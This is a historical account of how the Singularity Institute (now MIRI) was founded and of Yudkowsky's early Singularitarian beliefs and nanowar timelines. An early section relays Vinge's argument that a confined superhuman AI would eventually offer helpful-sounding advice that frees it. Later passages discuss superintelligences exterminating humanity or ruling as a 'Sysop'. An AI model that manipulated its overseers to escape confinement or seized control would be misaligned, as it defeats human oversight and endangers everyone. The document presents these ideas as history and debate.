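# The Founding and Early Mission of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence

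## The people and ideas from which the institute came

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in Georgia in July 2000. They meant to build an artificial intelligence that could improve its own design, and through it to create minds more intelligent than any human, and they wanted to do it soon. The organisation, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now holds nearly the opposite position. It advocates an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

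The founders met on a mailing list, and none of them came from a university or an AI laboratory. They took their central idea from a British mathematician and an American science-fiction writer.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not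 that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician at San Diego State University, supplied the name. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, he dates his first printed piece on the Singularity to an opinion column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge (1993) set out the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Whichever route led there, progress would then run at the speed of the new minds, which would create still more intelligent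 ones. Human models of the future would stop working at that point, which is why it is called a "singularity", the mathematical term for a point where a function breaks down.

Good had mentioned control only in a subordinate clause, and Vinge thought he had passed over the most disturbing part. One proposal at the time was to confine a superhuman machine and use only the results that people had examined. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. (At that ratio, the prisoner has almost two years to think for every minute that passes outside.) Sooner or later the prisoner would come up with helpful-sounding advice that, if followed, would set him free. Vinge also doubted that designers could build safe rules into the machine, since rules strict enough to work would make it weaker than unrestricted rivals, and competition would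 favour the rivals. He thought bans would fail because the technology's military and economic advantages were so large that any country that banned it would only let someone else get it first. He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening.

If nobody can prevent or contain superhuman intelligence, people can only influence how it starts. Vinge compared the situation to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, though he admitted that the right push might be hard to identify. A reader who accepted this whole argument could reasonably decide that the useful thing to do was to help build the first superhuman mind, which is close to what the institute's founders decided. Vinge did not draw that conclusion himself. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

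### What the founders meant by the word

"Singularity" has since acquired other meanings, so readers who know the word from later books can easily misread the early documents. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, his statement of what supporters of the Singularity stood for, Yudkowsky (2000) used the word to mean only the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He acknowledged that some people used it to mean a drastic change brought about by accelerating technological progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made that second sense familiar, above all with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

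Yudkowsky (2007) later divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools. Believers in accelerating change, including Kurzweil, hold that technological change reinforces itself and follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when a given invention will arrive. Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being that smart, just as you can't know where a chess computer will move unless you play as well as it does. The "intelligence explosion" school, where Yudkowsky put Good and himself, holds that minds that improve minds create a runaway feedback loop. The mild forms of these views are compatible, but the strong forms conflict, because anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will arrive without changing the curve.

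An institute with three founders makes sense only if the singularity is defined by the first machine able to improve itself, because then a handful of people with the right design might matter a great deal. If it is defined as a point on a smooth curve of progress, the date depends on the whole world economy, and no small group can do much about it.

### The Extropians and the Foresight Institute

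Yudkowsky and the Atkinses met these ideas among transhumanists, people who think humans should use technology to overcome basic limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Much of the argument took place on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the group as techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists and lists as members the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson, who later became an economist.

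An exchange from November 1996 gives an idea of how they argued. Yudkowsky, who was then seventeen, offered a proof in four lines. Computer power doubles every two years. Suppose the researchers who achieve this are themselves computer programs: then it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum is

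2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

and computer power becomes infinite four years after the programs reach human level. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that the doubling needed a more detailed argument. He had already pointed out that the task of getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step.

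Hanson had the stronger argument. The sum comes to four years only if nothing but thinking time delays better hardware, with no waiting for factories or experiments, and every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Hanson's point about difficulty also applies to Good's original argument, which establishes that a machine could design a better one but not how long each round would take. By 2007 Yudkowsky was defending a more careful version, in which the growth need not be smooth and ends at physical limits.

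Members of the list also argued over whether anyone could say anything about life after the Singularity. Finney (1998) granted that people might be like ants compared with the minds that existed then, but thought people could still predict some simple things about those minds, as ants can about humans.

Eric Drexler described the other technology that the founders took for granted. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) set out what came to be known as molecular nanotechnology, in which machines the size of molecules would assemble objects atom by atom and could in principle copy themselves. Transhumanists hoped it would repair ageing bodies and make enormously powerful computers possible, but it also raised the possibility of new weapons. Drexler had also proposed the method of confining superhuman machines that Vinge rejected. According to the EA Forum's *Foresight Institute* entry, Drexler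 and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted such technologies, also in 1986.

Foresight held regular gatherings for its Senior Associates, where people from the mailing lists met people with money. The theme in spring 2000 was "Confronting Singularity", and photographs of the event show Drexler; the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle; Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems; and the investor Steve Jurvetson (Foresight Institute, *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering*, 2000). Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his technical paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in time for the gathering (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Brian Atkins attended and told the Extropians that it had been great for meeting people and finding funders. But he thought most participants were less well informed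 than he was, and their conservatism surprised him (Atkins, *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, 2000). Two months later he co-founded the Singularity Institute.

### The founders

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in September 1979 and grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. He left school in the eighth grade because of poor health, never attended high school or college, and taught himself. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians that he had found his vocation while reading *True Names*, a volume of Vinge's fiction he had borrowed from the library. When he reached a sentence describing a point where human history passes beyond understanding, he thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

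A few months later he wrote an essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity", and announced it to the list on 18 November 1996, the day after Hanson's reply (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*). In it he tried to convey how incomprehensible smarter beings would be, and he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Quotations from the essay may not date from 1996. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* was puzzled that an essay from that year mentioned the Singularity Institute, and another explained that the earliest copy they could find was one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000, after the founding, with links to the new organisation.

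In the 1998 post, written four days before his nineteenth birthday, he also conceded that superintelligences, which he called "Powers", might be dangerous. He recalled that at the time of the essay, two years earlier, he had been sure the Powers would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. He still expected them to be ethical, but he no longer thought that this ruled out their taking people apart for spare atoms, perhaps just for efficiency. This did not change his plans. He reasoned that every generation so far had died, that humanity would die out eventually in any case, and that some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to put it off. He added that his dedication would be much the same whether the probabilities in question were 0% or 90%.

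Less is on record about the other two. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who got to know Yudkowsky through the Extropians list. Sabine Atkins, whose maiden name was Stoeckel, came from Fürth in Bavaria and worked as a foreign-language correspondent. In *Introducing another Atkins*, she told the Extropians in September 2000 that she had joined the list at the end of 1998, mostly read it, met her husband there, and moved to the United States that July. She was thirty, retraining in web development and system administration, and already a director of the institute.

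The three were friends as well as collaborators. On 23 July 2000, in *RELI: My secret is out*, Yudkowsky (2000) revealed that he had just told his parents he did not share their religion. Until the month before, he had never posted between Friday night and Saturday night, because Jewish law forbade him to use a computer on the Sabbath. He thanked six people who had known and kept quiet, naming Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel first.

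### Two mailing lists and a scale of shock

By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a place to plan rather than speculate. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported three recurring complaints about the Extropians list: it had too little discussion of what to do now, no members with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. On 11 April 1999 he opened the Singularitarian list for people working to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He approved each member himself, based on their time, brains, influence or money. He noted that brains were in good supply, so he would relax the standards enough to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest.

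The charter of the one list devoted to bringing about superhuman intelligence barred members from discussing whether a future was desirable in principle, including whether anyone should create such an intelligence. Members could cite philosophy and ethics only briefly, in connection with a specific proposal. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions legitimate and sent them back to the Extropians list, where most members could pursue them.

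Yudkowsky was soon thinking about starting an organisation. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, a message to the Extropians in September, Yudkowsky (1999) asked who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, where their early money came from, and when they incorporated. He added that readers could surely guess why he wanted to know.

The second list, SL4, dates from February 2000 and became the institute's main forum. Its name stands for "shock level four", from a scale Yudkowsky devised to grade how advanced a future a person can contemplate without alarm. Level 0 is the general public, comfortable with existing technology. A person at level 2 can calmly consider exploring the galaxy. Level 3 includes nanotechnology and human-level AI, and level 4 is the Singularity. SL4 was for people who were no longer shocked by the Singularity and were ready to discuss it. Foresight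 Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". It recommended the scale as a tool for spreading ideas, since people find the levels below their own boring and those above flaky. Readers tended to take the scale as a measure of what excited them, but in October 2000 Yudkowsky objected in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that it was supposed to measure what no longer shocked them.

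Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian and one of the six who had kept Yudkowsky's secret, asked whether the new institute would study the coming Singularity and ways of dealing with it, or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence" (Atkins, 2000, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*).

Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He had already considered the danger by then. Vinge had raised the possibility of human extinction in print in 1993, and in 1998 Yudkowsky accepted that superintelligent AI might kill him and everyone he loved, and went ahead anyway. Learning of the danger therefore does not by itself explain why the institute, which was founded to hasten superintelligent AI, came to warn against it.

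## Singularitarianism, the belief on which the institute was founded

Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* is dated 1 January 2000, about seven months before the institute was founded. It defines a Singularitarian as a person who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by means of technology, and "who works to that end". This excludes people who merely expect superhuman intelligence, as well as those who would welcome it but do nothing to bring it about.

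Yudkowsky allowed a good deal of variation among Singularitarians. They could want only one particular kind of Singularity, treat it as a means to something else, think it merely better than the alternatives, or help out of curiosity. An AI could also be a Singularitarian. In an early draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle an absolute test for both people and AIs, but he had to hedge the principles so heavily that most of them stopped being interesting. He kept four as "definitional" and the others as descriptions of what most Singularitarians thought, and said that people could reject any of the others and still belong.

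### Where the word came from

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. Yudkowsky changed it to mean someone who advocates the event itself. He told the Extropians in December 2001 that the word now meant "Singularity activist" rather than "Singularity expecter", and that Plus had given permission for the change. In a later account, preserved in the edit history of the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, Yudkowsky recalls asking Plus for "ownership of the word" when he decided to build a movement.

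The new sense is older than the *Principles*. In March 1999 Yudkowsky was still using another list member's phrase, "Yudkowskian Singularitarians", which suggests that the second word on its own didn't yet mean his group. A month later he was using that word alone. In *Singularitarians policy*, a set of answers about his new mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) welcomed anyone trying to bring about the Singularity, even if they posted nothing for five years, and said a weekly summary would be enough for people who were just curious.

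Yudkowsky never had sole control of the word "Singularitarian". Anders Sandberg's *Transhuman Page*, a collection of links, included a "Singularity Club" for "Transtopian Singularitarians". It also described Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" as "dramatic, original and somewhat irritating". In September 2000 a member of Yudkowsky's list asked for a vote on changing the name to "Singularians". At the end of 2001 Max More (2001), president of the Extropy Institute, updated his glossary of Extropian coinages and mentioned "singularitarian" as an obvious word that he had not yet added.

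### The four definitional principles

The principle called Singularity concerns what a person expects to happen, and it sets few requirements. Yudkowsky thought that the details should make little difference to what people do. Someone who expects only enormously faster economic growth and an end to poverty should divide her efforts in about the same way as someone who expects the whole planet to become computers, with every human living in a private paradise. But he thought the details did change people themselves. He wrote that anyone who tries to picture the most intelligent being imaginable starts to reshape herself in its image, and may begin to treat parts of her own personality as human quirks to remove or work around.

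Under Activism, he scored people at 25% if they helped when a chance came along, 50% if they looked for chances, and 80% if they made full-scale plans and created chances. The scale measured will and dedication more than results, because he recognised that many supporters had nothing useful to do yet. He hoped this would change once the Singularity Institute existed.

Yudkowsky's principle of ultratechnology holds that the Singularity has to be a natural event that people trigger with technology. He distinguished technology, which you use by pressing a button, from magic, which you do by chanting a spell. Greater-than-human intelligence therefore has to involve better hardware, such as a new computer or an altered brain, and not just a brilliant new philosophy. He also ruled out destiny, meaning anything that will happen whatever people do.

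Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian did not exclude religious believers. Someone who thought that creating superhuman intelligence would set off Armageddon could qualify, provided she described the two as separate events and kept her faith out of the engineering. If Armageddon was her real goal, he thought she should call herself an "Armageddonist". He preferred believers to mention such views once and then keep quiet about them. He did not object to magic in principle, and said he would use a ritual for creating an AI "in a flash" if he were convinced it worked. But he expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies", and he thought the idea would fall apart if the term "Singularitarian" included them.

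Globalism excludes people who want a Singularity only for themselves. Yudkowsky imagined a woman who thinks that the first person to upload (transfer their mind to a computer) will win everything and leave the rest of humanity behind, and who wants to be that person. Although she is working to create greater-than-human intelligence, she isn't a Singularitarian. He compared the word to "libertarian", which means someone who wants liberty for everyone, for whatever reason, and doesn't include a man who wants it only for himself and could just as easily support a dictatorship.

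Globalism requires only that a Singularitarian share the fate of the majority, whatever it turns out to be. She doesn't have to be altruistic. She can be in it "for the godhood" if she believes that godhood is available to everyone else as well. She can believe that the first group to develop AI will control the universe, if she is willing to let another Singularitarian get there first. She can even believe that the Singularity will exterminate humanity and go on to better things, as long as she accepts that it will exterminate her too.

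Later summaries tend to soften this. *Singularitarianism*, a LessWrong wiki article by steven0461, Trenor and Sotala, describes the early movement as aiming at a singularity that benefits humanity as a whole. Most members surely hoped for that, but it wasn't part of the definition. Globalism requires only impartiality, and an AI that killed everyone would meet that requirement.

### What most Singularitarians were supposed to believe

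Yudkowsky described the hope itself in a descriptive principle he called Apotheosis, under which every human being would live forever and grow endlessly in intelligence and strength of personality. He noted that 150,000 people die every day, and wrote that he could look any suffering person in the eye because he was working to stop all of it permanently. He added that he could never promise this, because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up into spare atoms. He wrote that perhaps the superintelligences would then be right, and people who understood the matter equally well would agree and commit suicide.

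That deference makes sense only if greater intelligence brings better morals, which he still thought probable. He argued for it under the principle of Intelligence. A Neanderthal could not have followed the arguments that people now find decisive, and everyone he could look back on, including his own past selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong. People today are presumably in the same position, so there is at least one argument as deep as any they know that nobody has found yet. He called this his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. It is a fair reason to think that a smarter mind would know more about what is right, if there is anything to know, but it doesn't address whether the mind would act on that knowledge.

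Solidarity is the argument for creating a greater intelligence quickly. Yudkowsky argued that if humanity lasts another thousand years, someone will create one no matter what safeguards are in place. Someone may also create a superweapon, so people can choose only which comes first, "and at least intelligence can have conscience". Delay would leave that choice unchanged while people now living died of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them alive. Delay would also require coercion, which would probably drive the work into secret projects run by rogue states or terrorists.

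He thought that even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. The comparison works only if humanity is doomed anyway. Otherwise, people who die of old age leave others behind, and the Shiva-Singularity would kill those others too.

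His fellow Singularitarians also discussed what could go wrong. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated guide for newcomers, Gordon Worley rated the chance of disaster as high if anyone built the AI immediately, but he expected research to lower it within a few years. In one of his examples, an AI told to love its creator turns the universe into copies of that person. He put this among the "minor concerns" that any serious project would easily avoid. He worried more about an evil AI that would take all matter and energy for its own use. The institute's later warnings were much closer to the example he dismissed, in which an AI causes a catastrophe by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

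Nonsuppression is the principle that MIRI has most plainly reversed. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short, planet-wide war, and he opposed banning or regulating it all the same. His reasons were these:

- For every person who loves technology A and fears B, there is probably another who loves B and fears A. If they sabotage each other, the outcome passes to people with less foresight than either.
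- A ban in the Western democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorists.
- Fear of technology spreads. A politician who learned enough to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI.
- People cannot trust themselves to know which technologies to stop. He compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tires, and pointed out that AI might turn out to need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide.

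He made exceptions for stopping the spread of existing weapons and for opposing a project that deliberately attacks one's own. When he warned about mutual sabotage, he had already seen people argue that superhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. He treated them as one side in a quarrel among transhumanists that both sides would do better to avoid. MIRI now advocates an international halt, which is the kind of measure he hoped to prevent.

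Independence is about how Singularitarians should treat each other. If all the others died, the last one would carry on alone, because the Singularity is her own goal, not one assigned to her. Yudkowsky applied this to an organisation with an example in which Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to build an AI. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol. In his view, Alice is not Bob's patron, Bob owes her no gratitude, and Carol isn't really an employee, since each is using the others to reach a shared goal. He admitted that this might reflect his own philosophy more than anyone else's, and that it was not yet clear how well it would work.

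### Separating 2000 from 2001

The surviving copy of the *Principles* is version 1.0.2, which Yudkowsky revised on 19 April 2001, so any sentence in it may have been written more than a year after the date on the title. In October 2000, he had looked through the *Principles* while recommending them to another Extropian and noticed that they needed work.

Some passages can still be dated. The remark in "Activism" about the coming creation of the Singularity Institute must date from before July 2000. "Independence" had been written by September 2000, when Yudkowsky referred a critic to it by name. The idea is older, since he had already disclaimed any authority over other Singularitarians in the charter he wrote for his mailing list in April 1999. The activist definition also matches how he used the word in 1999.

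The three passages on "Friendly AI", his later term for an AI whose designers make sure it stays benevolent, look like additions. In Globalism he compares the Singularity to a tidal wave washing across a pond, too large for differences between individuals to matter, but then says that in the "Friendly AI" version it might respect each person's choices after all. In Apotheosis he recalls having once been sure that superintelligent beings would be extremely ethical, and says that the invention of Friendly AI has made things more complicated. He could have written the recollection in 2000, since he had said much the same in 1998, but the comment on Friendly AI is probably from the revision. The third passage, in Intelligence, is a single sentence that the paragraph doesn't need.

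There is no comparable evidence for the date of the passage on the Shiva-Singularity, which may well be from January 2000. But Yudkowsky left it in the text in April 2001, nine months after he had co-founded an institute to bring about the Singularity.

### Transhumanists, posthumanists and Kurzweil

More's glossary defines a transhuman as someone who prepares to become posthuman and takes every available option for self-enhancement. Singularitarians came out of the transhumanist movement and shared most of its hopes, but they cared about one event, the Singularity, and judged everything else by whether it brought that event closer. Worley explained that they worked only on the technologies that would lead to the Singularity, because other advances would either become pointless afterwards or go much faster. For example, a transhumanist might spend her career on life extension, which a Singularitarian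 would leave to the superintelligence.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky uses "posthumanist" for someone like the woman who wants to be the only upload, and hardly anyone else has used the word that way. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, applies it to authors such as Minsky and Kurzweil.

Kurzweil caused the most lasting confusion about the term. In a chapter of his 2005 book titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", he defined a singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. That person need not do anything about it or even want it to happen.

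Yudkowsky had seen the difference three years earlier. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002) replied to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought Kurzweil deserved credit for helping the public understand. In it, Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil was completely baffled by any talk of influencing the Singularity. He thought this was because Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences that it was inevitable. If someone's actions could speed it up or improve it, it might also come late or go badly without them, so in Yudkowsky's view Kurzweil saw every suggestion of something to do as a hole in his argument. Yudkowsky had also asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course.

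This is a hostile account by a rival, but Kurzweil's own definition supports its main point. The account also shows how much Yudkowsky's view had changed since he wrote the *Principles*. The *Principles* said that a person's picture of the Singularity should barely affect what she does, and it counted people who defined the Singularity as accelerating progress as Singularitarians. By 2002 he thought Kurzweil's version of accelerating progress left nothing for anyone to do. His later view was closer to right, because a person who believes the Singularity will arrive on schedule regardless has no reason to fund an institute.

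Kurzweil's readers far outnumbered Yudkowsky's, and the strict sense of "Singularitarian" became less common. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that people who kept the original sense should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) observed that few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians. The futurist David Wood still does, including on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he uses the word for a set of views about the possible emergence of human-level AI. Singularitarianism is also the S in TESCREAL, an acronym critics use for a group of futurist ideologies.

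### Was it a religion?

People have compared singularitarianism to religion since the movement began, and transhumanists did so themselves. Sandberg's page quotes a glossary that calls the Singularity "The Techno-Rapture". The novelist Ken MacLeod called it the rapture for nerds, after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave sinners behind. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan wrote that the Singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one.

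Yudkowsky was sensitive early on about Singularitarianism seeming like a cult. According to a list member's reply from December 1996, he advised the Extropians to leave their name out when they presented the Singularity to outsiders, since they were promoting the idea and "not the cult phenomenon". When someone joked in September 2000 that believers should be called "Eliezerarians", he answered, "This is not a cult", and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. He wrote the same evening that the Singularity was a physical event, and that nobody should care what he or Vinge thought about it unless they happened to be right.

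The *Principles* give a fuller answer under Ultratechnology, which says that the Singularity is a natural event, that people cause it with machines, and that it won't happen just because it ought to. This refutes the charge that Singularitarians believed in the supernatural. The comparison with the rapture also fails because, under Globalism, the Singularity treats everyone alike and so doesn't reward the faithful. Earlier drafts of the Alignment Forum entry likewise say that believers gain no long-term advantage over non-believers.

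Critics like Horgan, however, mostly objected that the belief meets the same needs as a religion, and the *Principles* supports this. In it, Yudkowsky offers an end to death and suffering, a vocation, and freedom from the ordinary guilt of living comfortably while others suffer. He describes people remaking their own characters by contemplating a superior being, and he wishes that all unhappy people could know there is still hope. The resemblance to religion is a reason to check the arguments for superhuman AI carefully, since people who want a conclusion this much are likely to judge the arguments for it too leniently. It is not evidence against superhuman AI, because a belief can meet all these needs and still be true.

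Some supporters also expected a godlike superintelligence that would run the physical world and stop anyone from harming anyone else without consent. Worley listed this idea among the movement's leading ones, under the name "Sysop", after the administrator of a computer system. When members of the Extropians list found it offensive in 2001, Yudkowsky replied that they were picturing a tribal chief. He argued that a nonhuman mind's motives could be as impartial as a law of physics, and that it would have no interest in bossing people about. This answers the complaint about tyranny, if someone can build a mind with such motives. Yudkowsky also called the Sysop a prediction, which the first Friendly superintelligence would be free to discard.

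The comparison poorly explains Yudkowsky's influence. In a conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar and Jessica Taylor on LessWrong, one contributor pointed out that Kurzweil's books fit the idea of a techno-religion much better, but Yudkowsky set out to create a community concerned about the dangers of AI and succeeded. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had wrongly assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

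## Fear of nanotechnological war as the reason for haste

The *Principles* explain why Yudkowsky wanted a greater intelligence, but not why he wanted it by 2010, or preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, chose those dates because he expected a war fought with molecular nanotechnology, which he called "nanowar", and thought it might kill everyone on Earth. He was still revising the plan in April 2001. After the institute's founding he added a note calling much of it obsolete, and singled out the software timeline, the open-source method and the instructions for setting up an institute. He did not single out the argument about nanotechnology, which goes like this:

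1. Molecular nanotechnology is coming soon, probably by about 2010.
2. Nanotechnological weapons lack the features that have kept nuclear war from happening, so war is likely to follow.
3. Such a war could wipe out humanity, and perhaps all life in the Solar System.
4. A superintelligence would be powerful enough to prevent it.
5. AI is the only route to superintelligence that people can speed up enough to beat nanotechnology.
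6. AI must therefore come first, and nobody can afford to be "picky" about what kind of Singularity they get.

Yudkowsky judged outcomes by whether intelligent life would survive. He wrote that a war with billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure". Complete failure meant the end of all intelligent life in the Solar System, because nobody would be left to build an AI later.

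### Dates at the "current rate"

He compared technologies by what he called CRNS, for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is the date when the world would reach a given technology if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies arrived first. The date for uploading, for example, assumes that nobody has nanotechnology, which would make uploading far easier. He used the dates to judge how far off each technology was and which ones had a chance of arriving first, rather than as a sequence of predictions.

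| Technology | Date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012 at even odds, later 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

In July 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, a date that came from Drexler. In the plan he put the even-odds date at 2012, with a 65% chance of nanotechnology between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020. He then cited recent laboratory results and announcements of large investments, and moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He described his method as guessing from the guesses of experts. Drexler's own reasoning, at least in the 1993 forecast in Elon University's archive of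 predictions, was that trends in computer miniaturisation would shrink devices to the size of molecules around 2015, which is some way from a machine that can build weapons.

On these numbers, AI would arrive about ten years too late unless someone accelerated it. Yudkowsky thought this could be done because AI was easy to invest in. In August 1999 he wrote in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* that people could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers, whereas enhancing a brain by surgery takes a full hospital, and uploading takes either nanotechnology or a laboratory too big to hide. He thought the thirty-year gap for uploading was impossible to close.

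The table lists one technology that would arrive before AI without any help: the adults re-engineered for rationality. Yudkowsky did not think they could stop a war by themselves. He imagined that a desperate government or company might hand its nanotechnology over to them if they already had a reputation for being incorruptible, but he gave this only "a fringe probability".

### From grey goo to deliberate weapons

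Yudkowsky's view of the likely disaster changed during 1999. In January he expected researchers at the Foresight Institute, or at Zyvex, a company trying to build Drexler's assemblers, to publish their results naively. Someone would then reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that consumes everything it touches. He thought the other likely outcome was a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. By August he said he worried about "deliberately developed weapons", not goo, and in the plan he called nanowar far likelier and far deadlier than an accident. People who say that the institute began out of fear of grey goo are therefore citing a scenario he already considered the lesser danger.

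He also estimated that, after the first assembler, goo designed for military attack would take three months, spacecraft six months, shields against accidental grey goo a year, a working lunar colony two years, and uploading four. He thought there would never be shields against military goo. If Zyvex succeeded, he expected the US government to confiscate the technology and then conquer the world, keep the secret, or lose the secret and face a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He thought each path would end in either a dictatorship or a nanowar.

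Yudkowsky did not expect deterrence to work as it had for forty years of Cold War. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanoweapons do not. He presumably had in mind the usual account of nuclear deterrence, in which a country can normally tell who launched a missile, and enough of its own missiles survive to hit back. Bombs also need rare materials and large plants that rivals can watch. A weapon that copies itself out of common materials might have none of these limitations.

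Mark Gubrud's "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, was one of the works that had convinced him. Gubrud argued that rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to rearm first, and that once their forces were in close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage. Nuclear weapons would become vulnerable, and nobody could be sure what was in the other side's secret and untested arsenals.

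This part of the argument has held up fairly well as a conditional claim. *Deterring Emergent Technologies* (Geis and Hailes, 2016), by two retired US Air Force colonels, addresses much the same question and also lists nanotechnology among the advances that might prove particularly dangerous. But showing that an arms race would be unstable falls far short of showing that it would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, and that he didn't know how long the software for each would take. He still thought that most of the Earth's population would probably become casualties, with "a significant probability" that nobody would survive.

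### The 30% estimate

In March 1999, Yudkowsky wrote in an Extropians thread titled "Yudkowsky's AI (again)" that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". A list member who posted as den Otter quoted the passage in a reply on 25 March. Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superhuman, and expected nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic date for Elisson, his own AI project, was 2006, and his earliest date for nanowar was 2003. He asked whether readers now saw why he wasn't being picky.

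He wrote something looser than the forecast later summaries attribute to him, which is that nanotechnology had at least a 70% probability of exterminating humanity between 2003 and 2015 unless someone built a friendly AI first. He didn't define "making it" or blame nanotechnology for all of the other 70%, and he thought an AI might well turn out hostile. The years come from two different estimates, with 2003 as the earliest date and 2015 as the realistic one. His point was that he would accept any kind of AI, not only a friendly one.

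Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a superintelligence could invent new ways to kill people faster than they could defend themselves. He wanted to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself, and to wait out the trouble on Mars. Yudkowsky replied the same day that if everyone reasoned like this, they would all sabotage each other, and den Otter's chance of being the winner would be at most one in a hundred. He preferred a superintelligence to "ravenous goo" because the superintelligence might be benevolent and the goo certainly wouldn't be.

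The next day another member, Billy Brown, quoted Yudkowsky as calling it "a fifty-fifty coinflip" whether superintelligences would treat humans well. Yudkowsky had added that this was still an order of magnitude better than all the other happy outcomes put together.

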